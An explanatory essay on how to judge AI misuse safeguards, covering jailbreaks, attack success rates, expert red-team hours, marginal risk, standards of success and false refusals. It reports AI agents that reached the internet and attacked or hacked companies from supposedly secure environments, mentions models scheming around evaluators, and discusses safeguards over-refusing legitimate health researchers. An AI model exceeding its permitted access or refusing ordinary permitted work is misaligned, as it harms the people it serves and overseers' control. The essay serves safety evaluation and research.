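# How to judge whether AI safety research works, and how to choose what to research next

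## Safety research, safeguards and the harms they are meant to prevent

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it concerns misuse, which is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to write malware, commit fraud or plan an attack with a pathogen. Developers use safeguards to stop or hinder misuse. They train chatbots to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and ban abusive accounts. Users get past many of these safeguards by prompting the model in particular ways, called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works for nearly any harmful request.

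In June 2026 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur who campaigns for faster AI development, called AI safety research a failure because people can still jailbreak the models. The title of a Nuclear Threat Initiative article from that September gives the opposite reading: *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. Jailbreaks alone don't settle much, because a jailbreak shows only that a safeguard failed on some occasion. It doesn't show how many other people tried and gave up, what the successful ones did with the answer, or whether they could have found it elsewhere.

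### From a finding to a change in harm

Research has to pass through several steps before it reduces harm. Researchers make a finding, someone turns it into a technique, and a company deploys the technique in a product. The product then behaves differently, perhaps by refusing requests that it used to answer. If all goes well, people who want to misuse the product achieve less, and so cause less harm.

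A safety finding can be true, lead to a technique that works, and change how a deployed app behaves without reducing harm. Suppose researchers discover that a small language model can recognise requests for phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), even when the user disguises the request. They build a filter that catches 95 of 100 test requests. A company installs it in its chat app, and the app stops writing the messages. The fraudsters then switch to another company's model, and the number of stolen passwords stays the same.

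The fraudsters' behaviour is an example of displacement, in which misusers move from a protected system to a less protected one. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect this: safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, so an attacker stopped by one model could look for a less protected one.

A safeguard can also fail to prevent harm much earlier, at deployment. It may have excellent test results and still protect nobody because companies haven't put it into use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies run models behind closed doors and in many cases have not deployed safeguards internally.

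Short statements of why safeguards research helps often leave out these steps. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, gives this theory of change for safeguards that operate while a model is in use: hardened layers on top of an unsafe model will fend off attacks, monitor for misuse and prevent the model from causing harm. It doesn't mention the company's decision to deploy the layers or the misuser's other options. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research nonprofit GovAI, covers the steps closest to the harm in more detail. It divides misuse into three stages, the first being when a malicious actor gains the capability to do harm, and different interventions can target each stage. An image generator that blocks pornographic deepfakes of real people acts at the first stage. Harm may also fall because of something later, such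 as better policing, for which the image generator's developer can't claim credit.

An output is what research or a safeguard produces, such as a paper or a refusal. An outcome is a change in harm in the world, such as fewer stolen passwords in the phishing case. Because outcomes are hard to observe, researchers usually measure a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the outcome. A common proxy for the strength of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests or test conversations that obtain the harmful answer. The attacks often come from a red team, people a developer engages to find weaknesses in its safeguards by trying to defeat them. The phishing filter's attack success rate of 5% was accurate, but it couldn't be used to tell whether fewer passwords were stolen.

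The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure or the research. Suppose password thefts fall by a tenth in the year after the filter arrives. If banks replaced passwords with something safer that same year, thefts might have fallen by a tenth without the filter. The same comparison applies to the AI system itself. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the system than with the other tools available, and marginal risk is the risk the system adds to what existed without it. A refusal can remove at most the marginal risk, so refusing to write the fraudster's message achieves very little if a search engine would have given them an equally good one.

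### Misuse and models that act wrongly by themselves

The harms discussed so far involve a person with bad intentions, but AI systems can also cause harm on their own. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how these agents had communicated and collaborated, and notes that agents at Anthropic had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Banning abusive accounts doesn't prevent such attacks, because no abusive account is involved.

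AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides its technical work along this line, with a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse and separate Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control. The distinction matters for Verdon's complaint because a jailbreak is evidence about safeguards against misuse, but provides little evidence about research on whether a model will pursue goals nobody gave it. That research might be going well or badly for different reasons.

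### Five safeguard practices

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, August 2026) maps five current practices for preventing extreme misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Data filtering and post-training change the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply to the service through which people use the model, and pre-deployment evaluation helps developers decide whether to release it.

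Developers can filter training data before they train a model, removing dangerous material from the text or images it will learn from. They usually do this with a classifier, a program that sorts content into harmful and harmless. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI post from the period of GPT-4, gives the example of OpenAI removing sexual and violent content from the data for its image generator DALL-E 3. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, groups filtering with "unlearning", the removal of specific knowledge after training, because both aim to leave the model without the harmful ability. Filtering is appealing because its effect lasts. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could also serve censors, a model cannot produce information absent from its initial training unless someone trains it further or supplies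 the information as context. But experimenting with training data is difficult, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense, error and slow feedback among the difficulties.

Dual-use knowledge is a harder problem for filtering, because the biology that a vaccine designer needs may also help an attacker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes this but still favors filtering, on the grounds that robust post-training safeguards are lacking. It argues that a developer could train the dual-use material back in at reasonable cost, while doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. It also suggests that developers could filter out text about how evaluators test and monitor AI systems, so that a model that acts wrongly by itself would be worse at scheming around those evaluators.

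Post-training adjusts how a model behaves after it has learned from its data. Developers show it examples of good responses to irresponsible requests, or have people or another AI system score its answers and then train it towards the high-scoring ones. The model learns to refuse, but sometimes it also refuses legitimate requests, which is called false refusal. The underlying knowledge mostly stays in the model, which is why a clever prompt can still bring it out. According to Clifford, OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4, released in 2023, and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a misuser may not need a jailbreak. Clifford cites a study in which researchers reversed the refusal training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

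Developers can also monitor the system while people use it. Classifiers screen requests and answers, and block some of them. The results also form a record of each user, and someone whose requests are repeatedly blocked may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. Clifford notes that monitoring also helps developers find patterns of misuse they hadn't anticipated, so they can repair the other safeguards. Users lose some privacy, although a company can compile reports on broad patterns without its staff reading anyone's conversations.

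Access control governs who can use which capabilities, and on what terms. In its simplest form, a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). Users then can't remove the safeguards by editing a few lines of code, as they often can with a downloaded model. A stricter company might check identities or reserve its most capable system for vetted customers. A company that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control and has no reliable way to take the weights back.

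Pre-deployment evaluation tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It guards against misuse indirectly, by helping the developer decide whether to release the model and under what conditions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large example, in which 527 people without specialist expertise wrote chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, and 67 experts judged them. Where the results met or approached the threshold for material uplift, most notably in the radiological domain, the developer trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the problem and updated its content moderation before releasing the model more widely. The paper calls for retesting after such repairs, which is sensible because no one knows how well a repair worked until it is tested. A developer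 can use such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

Since any one of these practices can fail, developers combine them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. It also reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard of success, which is disputed. It is even less clear how well the layers work outside tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

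### How much research looks past release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure where research effort goes. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and they added the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories. For most of the analysis they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

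Company safety research clustered in model alignment and in testing and evaluation. Most of the testing concerned models before deployment. Two AI models classified only around 15 to 35% of the testing papers as dealing substantively with what happens after release, with little difference between companies and universities. Only four papers in the database addressed moderation and filtering, on which monitoring depends.

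The team also searched all the papers, not only those about safety, for words connected with high-risk uses and effects of deployed systems. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output).

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
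| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Behavioural effects, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Companies published nearly as much on accuracy as universities did, although they published less than half as much overall. Accuracy is also the problem that paying customers are most likely to notice. No paper in the behavioural group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

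The 4% figure is a share of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. By the same measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, so companies were not neglecting safety as such. The search matched words, not stages of deployment, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. A more serious problem for the question of misuse is that the list of areas has no entry for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and catches online crime mainly through the words "spam" and "phishing". A company paper on finding malware authors among live users could therefore be missing from the table. Companies may also do work that they don't publish, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind has held research back for competitive reasons. The small number of papers on moderation and the share of testing papers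 that cover what happens after release are better evidence for the gap than the 4%, though they too describe the literature only up to March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, and also a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself and so draws attention away from how people use it. If one failure might be catastrophic, that is a reason to concentrate on testing before release. Clifford makes a version of this argument about misuse, suggesting that developers should perhaps not release sufficiently dangerous models until prevention becomes more reliable. But the risk of catastrophe doesn't explain why so few people check afterwards whether the tests predicted anything.

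Part of the explanation is that companies hold the logs of what users asked and what the models did, and those logs could expose them to lawsuits. Outside researchers work from incidents that reach the press and a few collections of chat records. Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered system in which verified academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. Firms that take part would get legal protection. They also point out that products businesses build on a model through an API may lack the safeguards of the developer's own chat app. They found little or no published research on how well these businesses install their own safeguards. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while preserving privacy, covered users of the company's app but not those business customers.

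## Deciding what would count as success

Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its model, and 100 people try to misuse the model. The safeguard stops 99 of them. The other person gets through after 40 hours of work and may publish the method. The safeguard also blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests.

People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about whether the safeguard succeeded, because they judge it by different standards. Arguments about AI safety use at least five such standards. An evaluator has to choose among them before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that supports the answer they wanted.

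### No successful bypass

The strictest standard is that nobody gets past the safeguard. Verdon's complaint about jailbreaks relies on this standard, and the US government came close to applying it in June 2026. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that, according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model. DW notes that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

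This strictness makes sense for some harms. If a model could help one person start a pandemic, stopping 99 others isn't enough. A bypass is also easy to verify, because someone can demonstrate it without estimating what attackers would otherwise have done.

But hardly any safeguard meets this standard. Xander Davies, who attacks models to test their safeguards, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has jailbroken every model it tried. If every safeguard fails, a developer can't use the standard to choose between two of them, and a funder can't use it to tell whether research has improved them. The standard also gives a jailbreak that produces a rude joke the same weight as one that produces instructions for building a weapon.

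A defender of the standard could reply that it should cover only a few catastrophic harms, and that any model that can't meet it should be withheld. That position is consistent, but the protection then comes from not releasing the model. The government itself accepted less than the standard when it lifted the order around the start of July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The agreement to report malicious activity suggests that more of it was expected. CyberScoop reported that the models returned with new classifiers meant to address jailbreaks.

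### Bypass too costly for most attackers

People who work in computer security often ask how hard a defence is to break, because they expect that somebody can break it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. Davies measures time instead. His team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. He calls that real progress, although both models failed by the strictest standard.

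One reason to measure how much time, money and skill misuse takes is that most misusers have limited amounts of each, so requiring more should put many of them off. The amount required also changes by degrees, which lets researchers see whether they are improving.

However, only the first attacker pays the full price. If 40 hours of skilled work costs $4,000 and 1,000 people copy the published method, the cost averages $4 each. Davies's 10-minute break used a public attack that his team already knew, so the time depended on what other people had published as well as on the strength of the model. A government may also be able to afford an attack that is too expensive for most criminals.

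One response is to measure how easily a method spreads. Anthropic published a draft scale for this in July 2026, covering jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
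- How easily can an attacker find the method?

A method already public gets the full score on the last question, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but can't lower it. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar industry rating in the style of CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws.

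On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak is at level 0 if it takes attackers no further than their existing tools, even if it is public and takes little effort. The level therefore depends partly on what attackers could do without the model, not only on how much effort the jailbreak takes.

### Less harm than without the safeguard

A safeguard may succeed despite some bypasses if it leaves less harm than there would have been without it, given the other tools misusers have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to make the comparison for open-weight models. Their framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps, which they illustrate with sexual images of real people made without consent:

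1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here individuals and online groups make images of public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that existed already. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates the removals.
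4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open-weight model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the adapted model, people without expertise can use it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. The models run on phones and laptops, so nobody can recall them, but platforms could still act against the adapted models and the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

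They concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. In February 2024 they judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. By July 2026 Anthropic was trying to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, so we can't apply the low estimate to newer models.

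Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six couldn't show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Two of the researchers later clarified in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a marginal risk isn't necessarily a small one.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative article calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse attempts described in its September 2026 threat report. By this standard, though, disrupting an attempt reduces harm only if the person didn't get the same help somewhere else.

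What counts as success depends heavily on the baseline, the situation used for comparison. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real software flaw. In December 2021, if no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. That seems right for one old flaw, but such comparisons are more troubling when the baseline is other companies' AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may then look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw.

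Comparisons of this kind are nevertheless common. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. The same model would therefore need less checking as the best closed models improved. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping their own safeguards strict does little to reduce overall risk. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure how capable or well protected a rival's model is. Some risks also grow with the number of users, and people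 may combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

There is also a moral objection. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and points out that a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't excuse the first. The post originally estimated that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter showed that it could be far smaller. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever AI comes first has a 90% chance of doing so. The total risk is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The author accepted the correction, but it makes the moral problem worse, because the third developer can truthfully say that it adds less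 than three percentage points to a total risk of almost 90%.

These objections are mostly to the choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues still call marginal risk a generally sensible approach, because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. An evaluator can address much of the problem by fixing one baseline at a date before the present models and reporting it alongside the current one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still lack a shared baseline.

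### Less harm across society

A fourth standard is whether society as a whole suffers less harm, whatever the cause. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Most safeguards act on the first two steps, while adaptation means acting on the later ones.

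Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who sends targeted phishing messages to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to work by training staff and restricting who sees sensitive files (defence). It can also put misleading documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gets less of value (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues think society will need these kinds of measures more as AI becomes cheaper to build, because more developers will be able to release capable models and some won't add safeguards. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

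Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil), arguing that a model often lacks the information to tell misuse from ordinary use. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the danger in the linked web page, which the model never sees. The model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

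A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket statements, since some interventions work best in the model. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that training models to refuse is useless. Their argument also has much less force against monitoring and account bans because, as they say, an analyst who can review hundreds of one user's requests knows far more than a model deciding whether to answer one.

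It is harder to say how to measure success across society. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how users interact with the output. The paper is not about misuse, but an evaluator who studied misuse by measuring mainly the model would likewise learn little about society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes starting by defining the shock that society should withstand, listing the capacities thought to matter, and choosing indicators for each. Until such a shock happened, the indicators would still be proxies for how well society could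 withstand it.

The total may also not show who bears the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model put a great burden on everyone else. For instance, people can no longer trust a video just because it looks real, and that burden doesn't fall on the company that built the video generator.

### Readiness for severe harms from later systems

Some safety work is meant for AI systems that don't exist yet. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why AI developers may not be able to do the same: some harms could be global or irreversible, abilities may improve before safeguards are ready, and an AI system might conceal what it can do. On this view, success means having protection in place before anyone needs it.

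Success is hard to define because nothing seems to count as failure. A year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with good preparation and with there having been no danger. As a partial answer, Stelling and colleagues propose that a company should state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then commit to safeguards that match each level of danger. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level, the safeguards must be as strong as the company specified for that level, or the company pauses. An outsider can check whether the company kept such a commitment, but it is harder to know whether the levels were right, because that depends on evidence about harms that haven't occurred.

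Few companies have done this in writing. Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and no company reached 25% on defining the risk it would accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

### The same safeguard under each standard

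The safeguard that stopped 99 of 100 attackers fares differently under each standard.

| Standard | Result | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| No successful bypass | Fails | Whether anyone got through |
| Bypass too costly for most attackers | Passes for now, and may fail if the method is published | The time, money and skill needed, and how far the method spreads |
| Less harm than without the safeguard | Unknown | What the 99 did next, and what the last attacker could have done with other tools |
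| Less harm across society | Unknown | Whether other defences limited the damage, who paid for them, and what the blocked users lost |
| Readiness for later systems | Unknown | Whether the safeguard would hold on a more capable model, and what the company will do if it doesn't |

Three of the five results are unknown, even though the example came with exact figures. Suppose the attackers wanted phishing messages, and 90 of the 99 got equally good ones from another company's model. Then the safeguard stopped nine attackers at most. If they wanted help with a pathogen and couldn't get it anywhere else, the safeguard stopped 99, but the one who got through might cause more harm than all the phishing.

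The false refusals don't affect the first two results. A developer could make every bypass impossible by refusing every request, so neither standard is much use without a limit on false refusals. Anthropic describes this trade-off for Fable 5, whose classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. On a service that receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, a false refusal rate of 0.5% means 50,000 refusals a day. If many of those requests came from people repairing insecure software, the safeguard could even increase harm across society.

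### Writing a testable claim

After choosing a standard, an evaluator still needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Williams and colleagues quote a condition from OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, under which the company could relax its safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this condition, because people can always disagree about what is meaningful or severe.

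A testable claim names the harm, the actor, the actor's resources, the comparison, the period and the result that would refute it. Kapoor and colleagues' first step supplies the harm, the actor and the resources. For the invented safeguard, a claim about the harm it prevents could read:

> In the six months after release, people with no programming experience who are each given $500 and 40 hours will build a working password-stealing program in a closed test network no more often with this model than with the best free model available on the release date. A success rate more than two percentage points higher with this model would refute the claim.

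If the success criterion didn't specify the actor and their resources, the company could test the safeguard on beginners and then advertise it as protection against professionals. The criterion also has to fix the comparison, or the company could wait for a rival to release something worse and compare its safeguard with that. The period matters because someone may publish a jailbreak months after a successful test, so the company would have to repeat the test before the six months were over.

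The evaluator also has to check that the test is large enough to refute the claim. One success among 100 attackers is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, so a trial of that size couldn't reliably detect a difference of two points. This claim is about what people can do with the model. To test a claim about harm across society, the evaluator would have to count something like passwords actually stolen. For a claim about readiness, the evaluator would specify which safeguards must be working before the company releases a model with a given ability.

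### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values

A well-written claim can settle a disagreement about facts. Evidence could show whether fraudsters move to another model, how quickly a jailbreak spreads and whether a chatbot adds anything beyond what a search engine provides, even if nobody has collected that evidence yet. Other disagreements would remain even if both sides accepted all the numbers.

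People can disagree about how much weight to give rare catastrophes. Suppose one kind of misuse kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Both average 1,000 deaths a year. Someone who cares only about the average would spend equally to prevent either. Someone else might put the catastrophe first because society may never recover from it. A third person might put the yearly deaths first because they are certain, while the 1 in 10,000 chance is an estimate. Better evidence could change the third person's mind, but probably not the second's.

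False refusals mix facts and values in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an image generator can't determine whether the person in a requested nude image consented, just as a chatbot can't determine whether an email is for phishing. They think refusing all nudes is worthwhile but refusing all emails is hard to justify, because they think people would lose more if chatbots refused to write emails.

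The argument over competitors' models also raises a factual question, whether one company's restraint would lower the total risk, and a moral one, whether a company may add a little to a danger that others have already created. Researchers can't answer the moral question by measuring marginal risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accepts that deciding which risks are worth their benefits requires public discussion. For now, AI companies mostly make this decision themselves. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated limit on risk still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that unstated limit is hard for outsiders to examine.

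## Testing how well a safeguard holds

Developers and outside testers check whether a safeguard works by attacking it. They usually report one or more of three numbers: the attack success rate, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the false refusal rate. A poor safeguard can do well on any one of them.

### Attack success rate

Testers begin with a list of requests that the model should refuse. They send each one to the model, usually after altering it with an attack method, and a person or another AI model judges whether the answer contains the harmful content requested.

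The same attack success rate can describe two different safeguards. Suppose a test tries each of 20 requests many times, and 5% of the attempts succeed. One request might succeed every time and the other 19 never, in which case the developer has a single gap to find and close. Or every request might succeed one time in 20, in which case an attacker can get any of them through by trying repeatedly.

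If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rate that looks low for one attempt can be high for a patient attacker:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

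The formula can also be used to calculate the chance per attempt from the chance over several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* puts sophisticated attackers' chance of success within ten attempts at one in two, which corresponds to about 7% per attempt. In practice, though, the attempts affect one another. Attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances, while a company may ban an account after a run of blocked requests, which lowers them.

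Many tests allow the attacker only one message. In 2026 the networking company Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and whole conversations. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time with conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or a conversation may simply give the attacker more attempts. Four independent attempts at 2% would succeed about 8% of the time, and two at 65% about 88% of the time. But the most resistant model in one test may not be the most resistant in the other, so these calculations don't show which explanation is right. Testers could find out by comparing ten messages in one conversation with ten messages in separate conversations. Under either explanation, the conversation figure is closer to what misusers can do, since nobody limits them to one message.

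Neither version of the rate reflects how much harm an answer could do, so a rude joke counts as much as instructions for a weapon. A judge without the relevant expertise may also count an answer as a success when it looks dangerous but is wrong.

Many tests also use a fixed set of attacks. A developer can train a model to resist those attacks, and the measured attack success rate will fall even if a new attack would work as well as before.

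### Hours to find a universal jailbreak

Expert red teams avoid the problem of fixed attacks by looking for new attacks suited to the model they are testing. They work until they find a single method that gets the model to comply with a large share of the harmful requests, and they record how long that took.

The best-known figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for biological misuse, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as a model released six months earlier. These appear to be the two models that Davies's team broke, the earlier one in about 10 minutes and the later one in over seven hours.

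Some of the difference could be luck, since an expert may have the right idea in the first hour or the thirtieth. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour of searching, the times needed to jailbreak two equally strong models would differ at least fivefold in about a third of comparisons, but at least 40-fold in only about 5%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of AISI's result, though it could easily explain smaller gaps between models.

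The result still concerns only two models. AISI claims only that the time needed to break safeguards is increasing for certain models and certain kinds of request. That is narrower than the UK government's statement, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that "huge strides are being made". FAR.AI's newer tests, in which two models withstood attack and two were easy to break, fit AISI's claim better.

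Davies argues in *State of Jailbreaks* that the gains come from companies investing in safeguards, such as separate classifiers or more training against attacks. More capable models tend to be a bit harder to jailbreak, but this difference is small compared with the 40-fold one. If that is right, a company can't assume that its next model will resist misuse better just because it is more capable. Davies adds that resistance varies a lot with the kind of harm, the company and the form of access, so a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak for biological misuse may not take that long for explosives.

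The time experts need to break a safeguard also differs from the time a criminal would need. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers a version of the model with some of its guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on the subject, and access to the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but a criminal without these advantages might need much longer. However, the testers are a small group with limited time, while thousands of people may try to break a popular chatbot. Using expert hours to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents therefore requires further assumptions about who the attackers are.

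### False refusals

A safeguard can improve both the attack success rate and the expert hours by refusing more, so testers also need to measure the false refusal rate. They can run a sample of real conversations with and without the safeguard and count the extra refusals. They can also write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how a dangerous virus enters cells, and count how many the model refuses. The first method will usually give a much lower number, because most real conversations are about things like emails and recipes, which a weapons filter isn't designed to block.

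A low average false refusal rate can also mean that a few people are refused very often. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 come from people who work on infectious diseases. If a biology filter blocks half of those and nothing else, the false refusal rate is 0.05%. Most users would never notice the filter, but it would make the service close to useless for people trying to stop an epidemic.

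Something like this reportedly happened during an outbreak of hantavirus, an infection that people usually catch from rodents, when AI safeguards blocked health researchers. We can't tell from such a report how often this happens, and even a count of refusals wouldn't be enough to show whether the blocking delayed anything important. But the report does point to a problem that an average over all users would hide. The false refusal rate also gives a refusal the same weight during an outbreak as in an ordinary week, even though a day's delay matters more during an outbreak.

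To weigh such drawbacks against the benefits, an evaluator has to estimate how rare misuse is. Suppose 100 of the 10 million requests come from people who want to spread a disease, and the filter stops 95 of them. It also blocks the 5,000 requests from researchers, or about 53 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Blocking that many could be worthwhile if one of the 95 harmful requests might have led to an epidemic, but it would not be if all 95 could have been answered from a textbook.

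Because about 98% of the blocked requests come from researchers, a company that banned everyone it blocked would mostly ban researchers. It could avoid some of these bans by letting verified researchers use a version with a looser filter, but it would then have to stop misusers from stealing or faking verified accounts.

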